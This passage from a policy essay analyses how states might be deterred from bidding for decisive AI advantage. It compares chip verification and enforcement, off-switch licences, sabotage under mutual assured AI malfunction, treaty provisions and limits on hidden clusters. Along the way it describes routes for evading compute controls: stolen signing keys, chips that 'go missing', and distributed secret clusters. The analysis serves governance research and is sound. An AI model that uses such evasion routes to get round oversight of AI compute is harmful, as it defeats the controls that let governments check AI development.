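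The authors think verification would probably be more stable than enforced rules, even though enforced rules sound safer. Under a verification agreement, a state that catches a violator can start racing immediately because its own chips are unrestricted. Under enforced rules, a violator that got around the controls could race while its rivals' chips were still restricted, and it could withhold its signature from any change that would lift those restrictions.

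Tampering with chips one at a time would be slow, which limits this danger. The worst case is a software flaw that allows the rules to be bypassed on a whole fleet at once. If P(W|D) were 0.55 under verification and 0.85 under enforced rules, defecting in the main case would be worth 0.74 and 1.15.

These figures apply only once a state has found a flaw. If there is a 10 per cent chance that any state will find one, enforced rules hold the other 90 per cent of the time, even against actors eager to defect from a verification agreement. Enforcement is therefore more attractive against a determined bidder than P(W|D) alone suggests. Its value depends on how secure the chips are, which nobody can know with much confidence before an attack.

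Verification has its own danger, because the unrestricted chips that allow a quick response would also allow a very fast race if the agreement collapsed. According to the paper, the prospect of such a race could strengthen deterrence by raising P(doom), but it would make any failure of deterrence worse.

They also concede that verification alone would become unstable if a state could gain a decisive advantage, or do catastrophic damage, by briefly breaking the rules. Enforced rules would then be better, because they could prevent the violation instead of only revealing it.

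### Would a violator have only a few hours?

In 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find that scenario particularly plausible because, if checks were almost immediate, a violator would have perhaps only hours to complete its decisive action before others could respond.

It still seems very unlikely that anyone could train a decisive model that quickly. On the earlier assumptions, 100,000 chips would need about 29 days for a run of 10^26 operations. Two million would need about 35 hours if they could all work on one run without losing efficiency, which is doubtful. The research that followed would take longer. Fitting the 18 months of research in *Agreements Have a Clock* into one day would require a speedup of about 550 times, far more than METR measured at Anthropic.

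A state using a model for a cyberattack, however, might break the rules only when it launched the attack, after months of permitted work or of secret preparations away from its governed chips. The attack could be over within hours. It would probably not bring lasting dominance, for the reasons given earlier, but a leader who expected it to might not be deterred by an alarm that came after the attack had begun.

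The 2025 argument is weaker where it assumes that checks would be almost immediate. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, was still recommending that government and industry prototype verification technologies and build a fully verifiable data centre. On Shavit's basic schedule, a violator could have four months from the start of a 90-day run before being caught. Even continuous checks on declared chips would miss a run on chips that inspectors did not know about.

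Scher and colleagues believe their verification-based treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but that advances in AI could weaken it. Until near-real-time checks cover almost all the relevant chips, a bidder can plan for months of undetected work. Four months is probably still too short for a bidder starting without a lead to win a lasting advantage, but it is long enough to build a lead that raises P(W|D) well above one half.

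## What could stop or deter a bid that lost supply does not?

If a penalty may come too late, one answer is to make the violation impossible. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo on the chip design that Aarne and Petrie later studied, argues for this because penalties after the fact may not work on their own if an AI catastrophe has such far-reaching consequences that any enforcement is "moot". All the major players would then need to be confident that "no player has the technical option" of breaking the rules alone. The memo is about catastrophe, but its reasoning also applies to a bid for decisive advantage, because punishment is just as useless against a winner who has escaped it.

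In the memo's design, trying to bypass the chip's checks, even by expert physical tampering, would permanently ruin the chip. Sensors would detect the intrusion, and a small incendiary charge might then destroy the circuits. The memo's goal was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. But *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave hardware-enabled monitoring its lowest grade for technological readiness, which is reserved for methods without a working prototype.

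Until someone builds such chips, governments must choose among imperfect measures, which affect different parts of the violator's calculation. Suppose a leader thinks a bid has a 30 per cent chance of success. If it fails, he has an 80 per cent chance of losing a chip supply worth 100, an expected loss of 80. By the earlier formula, any one of the changes below would be just enough to deter him.

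| Change | Prize worth 400 | Prize worth 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a new obstacle stops a bid that would have succeeded | 44% | 93% |
| Expected loss from failure, up from 80 | 171 | 1,714 |
| Reduction in the value of the prize | 53% | 95% |

### Can sellers switch off chips they have already sold?

An operating licence is a signed permission that a chip must renew periodically to keep working. A licensor can stop chips that are already installed by refusing to renew their licences, whereas a halt in deliveries leaves those chips running. If the chips stop early enough, the bid is less likely to succeed. The bidder also has more to lose if it fails, because it can lose the chips it has as well as those it was going to buy. If that raised the value at risk from 100 to 250, the expected loss would be 200, enough to deter the leader in the table from trying for the smaller prize.

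*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes an off-switch made of thousands of small security circuits scattered across each chip, each responsible for a simple operation that the chip can't do without. When the chip powers on, each circuit has a usage allowance of zero. The circuit generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licensor, and the licensor returns a signature that is valid only for that number. A genuine signature tops up the allowance, which runs down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops performing its operation. The chip has to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

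Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of them without damaging the nearby logic, whereas attackers usually need to find only one weakness. If the attacker had a 99.9 per cent chance of defeating each circuit, its chance of defeating all 10,000 would be about 1 in 22,000.

That figure assumes the attempts are independent, but a flaw common to all the circuits, or a stolen signing key, would defeat them all at once. Petrie recommends mixing circuits that rely on different kinds of cryptography, dividing control of the keys among several parties, and using separate keys for separate batches of chips. But the design is mainly meant to stop a secret private project, with perhaps a billion dollars, from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. A state with physical access to the chips would be harder to stop, partly because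 it may have helped design or make them, and a state is also the most likely source of a bid.

An off-switch also does not help with chips that lack one. The 32,000 chips in the earlier example of an illicit run are less than 0.2 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted, so a bidder could rely on older chips without the switch until they wore out.

Switches that work would act quickly. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, long enough to outlast a network failure, whereas deliveries in the earlier timetable ended seven months after the bid began. Licences would also stop the chips if governments couldn't agree on what to do, because they expire unless someone renews them, while an embargo starts only when governments decide to impose it.

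Much then depends on whose signature the chip accepts. If every major state has to sign, any one of them can shut down everyone else's chips by refusing. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of a group of major states could be enough, so an owner would lose the use of its chips only if all of them refused. This protects buyers from a hostile licensor, but a bidder that belonged to the group could sign its own licences.

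Buyers have good reason to worry about the licensor's power to disable their chips. A government could use it to pressure a rival that had broken no rule, and an attacker that destroyed every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently. These fears weaken the threat. With 250 at risk and a prize of 400, the threat deters bids with up to a 33 per cent chance of success if the buyer trusts that complying will prevent a shutdown. If the buyer sees a 40 per cent chance of a shutdown even if it complies, the threshold falls to 16.7 per cent, no better than a reliable threat to stop deliveries. Such a buyer might also buy or make chips without the switch.

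### Would rivals attack the project?

Sabotage and force can stop a bid before it succeeds, so they can work even though a winner would be beyond punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers already threaten one another in this way. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

A state that saw a rival trying to gain sole control of superintelligence would start with espionage. It could then secretly degrade the training run, openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the site or threaten other targets. The rival might not recognise the secret sabotage, because training runs are already unpredictable. Building the data centre underground for protection would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and other states could sabotage it during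 that time.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China trying to stop it:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent likely).
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60 per cent).
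3. If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that the whole argument holds. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down, which could mean a war between nuclear powers.

Delaney doubts the second claim partly because it is unclear where the red line lies. AI research speeds up gradually, and a leader could add chips and enlarge its training runs in steps too small to provoke an attack. But an unclear red line can still deter. Russian pilots, for example, don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but they are careful anyway. A rival could also make its limits clear by starting with small acts of sabotage.

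Governed chips would help here, because breaking a seal or expelling an inspector crosses a much clearer line than speeding up research does. Delaney also thinks the United States would find it easier to back down if China accepted limits too, and an agreement would already require China to do so. The 25 per cent estimate is for an open race, so it may be too low for a bid that breaks an agreement.

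Fear of escalation could still deter a bid. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think either country might risk war if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, but by then there could be little time left to respond.

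Defences against milder attacks could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, points out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes. Better algorithms and hardware might also eventually remove the need for large data centres, leaving rivals with no obvious target.

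Suppose the leader in the table puts the chance that rivals would stop his bid at 25 per cent. His chance of success falls from 30 to 22.5 per cent, which would not deter him from pursuing either prize. But an attack would also do him other harm, perhaps by destroying his data centres or starting a war. An extra loss of 112 would deter him from pursuing the smaller prize, and one of about 3,350 would deter him from pursuing the larger. A nuclear power can threaten losses on that scale, which sellers can't do by withholding chips. The leader has a reason to doubt the threat, though, because the attacker might suffer as badly.

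### What the draft treaty provides

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement meant to make the use of force more orderly. When one state accuses another of a violation, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the dispute continues, the executive council can call an inspection, and the accused must let the inspectors in within 24 hours.

If a state persists in trying to build superintelligence, the other members of the agreement are supposed to try trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, except in an emergency. After that, any member may use sabotage or force. The attacker must state publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for overthrowing a government. A state that leaves the agreement can still be attacked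 if it resumes the forbidden work, and it must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger chip clusters.

These provisions could work well against a small state that both the United States and China wanted to stop, but they are weaker against either of those two. The council begins with only the United States and China as members and can order an inspection only by consensus, so each could block an inspection of itself. The draft accounts for this by letting both run their own intelligence efforts, but the last resort would still be one nuclear power attacking another. The draft also forbids retaliation for a justified attack, but a state already breaking the agreement would have little reason to obey that rule.

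The precedents in the draft's commentary include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Could an agreement make winning less tempting?

A bid is less attractive to a state that can get much of what it wants by complying and doesn't fear that a rival will win first. Aarne and Petrie discuss several "balance of power guarantees" meant to keep any state from getting too far ahead.

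A cap on each state's total computing power would be among the simplest measures. It would require good tracking of chip sales but no special chips, and it would slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Caps on the size of training runs are also fairly practical, although better algorithms would still let states train better models within them. A cap on what models can do would be more direct, but it would need tests that no developer could cheat.

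States could also share access to the leading models, perhaps at a market price. Governed chips could protect a shared model from theft while letting each recipient use it privately, and the supplier could not take the model back. Another option is a mutual veto, in which each bloc can disable much of the others' computing power by withholding operating licences. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use the veto often. They see it mainly as leverage that a lagging state could use to persuade a leader to slow down or share its technology, and they compare it to a less violent form of MAIM.

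Such guarantees would help most with a state that acts out of fear. In the earlier example, a leader who would gain 400 by winning and lose 400 if a rival won would bid if his chance of success were above about 9 per cent. Removing the fear raises that threshold to 16.7 per cent, and halving the prize as well raises it to 28.6 per cent. But if a leader wants dominance for its own sake and values it at 4,000, halving the prize raises the threshold only from 2.0 to 3.8 per cent.

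One drawback of sharing models is that it gives a would-be bidder the best available model to start from. A bidder that had secretly freed its own chips could also use its veto to switch off everyone else's on the day it broke the agreement.

The leading state would have to give up a large advantage, so it would probably rather offer what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee, a promise that its AI will not threaten other countries' security. It might promise not to develop anything that would undermine their nuclear deterrents. Nobody can list in advance all the inventions that might do this, so checking the promise could mean monitoring the state's whole research system. A lagging state that accepted the promise might later be too weak to insist on anything better.

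*Demonstrating Restraint* explains why such promises are least convincing when they matter most. A consequence that would stop a government from breaking its word today may be trivial once AI has made the country far richer and more powerful. Delaney mentions building the promise into the AI itself, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. But Delaney suspects that the United States would be reluctant to accept such a strict constraint.

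*Demonstrating Restraint* notes that rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States would abuse one. Even modest reassurance might therefore keep them from starting a preventive war or stop a frightened government from making its own bid.

### How small can a secret cluster be?

Governments could also try to keep anyone from gathering enough unmonitored chips for a serious bid. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban clusters of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. They estimate that a cluster of that size would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, the level above which the agreement prohibits all training. At the same rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take 200 years.

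A bidder would therefore have to link many clusters. If each kept to the legal limit, 32,000 chips would need 2,000 clusters. But the legal limit matters less than the size that inspectors can find. Satellites can already find sites with about 10,000 chips, but Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A bidder that could hide 1,000 chips at each site would need only 32 sites. Training one model across them would be awkward, and the draft agreement bans research into making it easier.

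Hiding chips is easiest for a government, because it controls the police who would look for them. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could let chips "go missing", move them to a secret data centre and blame thieves or smugglers. The licensor could refuse to renew the missing chips' licences, but that helps only if the chips have working off-switches.

Any fixed limit also becomes too high as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a job that once took 32,000 chips would take about 1,200 after three years. This is one reason they would restrict research as well as hardware, although a few researchers with ordinary computers are much harder to find than a data centre.

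Limits on production would go further. The draft lets the council cap the number of AI chips made each year, leaving enough to replace old ones and expand modestly. Barnett and colleagues consider halting production altogether. They see no technical obstacle to this and think rival states could easily check that the factories had stopped.

Production limits would, however, weaken supply denial, which works mainly because rivals keep adding chips. If the rival in the earlier example could only replace its worn-out chips, the violator would have 81 per cent of the rival's computing power after two years instead of 13. If production stopped, the violator would have no deliveries to lose. Production limits are probably still worthwhile against a determined bidder, since they make the bid harder and sacrifice only a weak punishment.

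A limit on hidden chips can't stop a state from taking over the monitored data centres on its own territory. The state would have to expel the inspectors, so other governments would know at once. The run would then take about 29 days with 100,000 chips, and those governments would have to decide within that time whether to use force.

Several obstacles together could deter a bid that none of them would deter alone. If off-switches, sabotage and limits on hidden chips each had an independent 60 per cent chance of stopping a bid, they would reduce the leader's chance of success from 30 to 1.9 per cent, just low enough to deter him from the larger prize. In practice the obstacles would tend to fail together, because a state able to break the off-switches would probably also be good at hiding chips and protecting its data centres.

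### What is left for supply denial to do?

Withholding future chips is still a suitable response to ordinary cheating, such as disabling a meter to save money. Such offences are too minor for anyone to answer with force.

Supply denial can also prolong the effects of other measures. Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays a project by six months, but a bidder that can buy replacements may recover soon afterwards. Suppose an attack destroys half of a violator's chips on the day deliveries stop. After a year, the violator would have 18 per cent of its rival's computing power, compared with 36 per cent from the cutoff alone. If a bid failed for some other reason, such as a disappointing model, the loss of supply would also leave the bidder with fewer resources for a second attempt.

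The third use is as an alternative to violence. Governments that would never start a war over suspicious tampering might agree to suspend chip sales, which would show the violator that they took the matter seriously.

But having a milder option could delay the stronger action needed to stop a real bid. In the earlier timetable, seven months pass before deliveries end. If governments then wait six months to see whether the embargo works, thirteen months will have passed, which is longer than the follower in *Agreements Have a Clock* needed to catch up. An embargo also lets leaders say they have responded, which makes it easier to put off a more dangerous decision. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows states to skip sanctions in an emergency, but someone must first recognise the emergency.

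Ruling out an embargo might not make governments any bolder, because many would do nothing if the only alternative were bombing a nuclear power. It would be better to stop deliveries at once, demand access for inspectors within days and prepare stronger measures without waiting to see what the embargo achieves. A bidder would have much more reason to keep inspectors out than a company that had tampered with its chips to avoid a fee. A refusal wouldn't prove that a bid was under way, since some governments would refuse for other reasons, such as protecting military secrets, but it would be a good reason to stop relying on the embargo.
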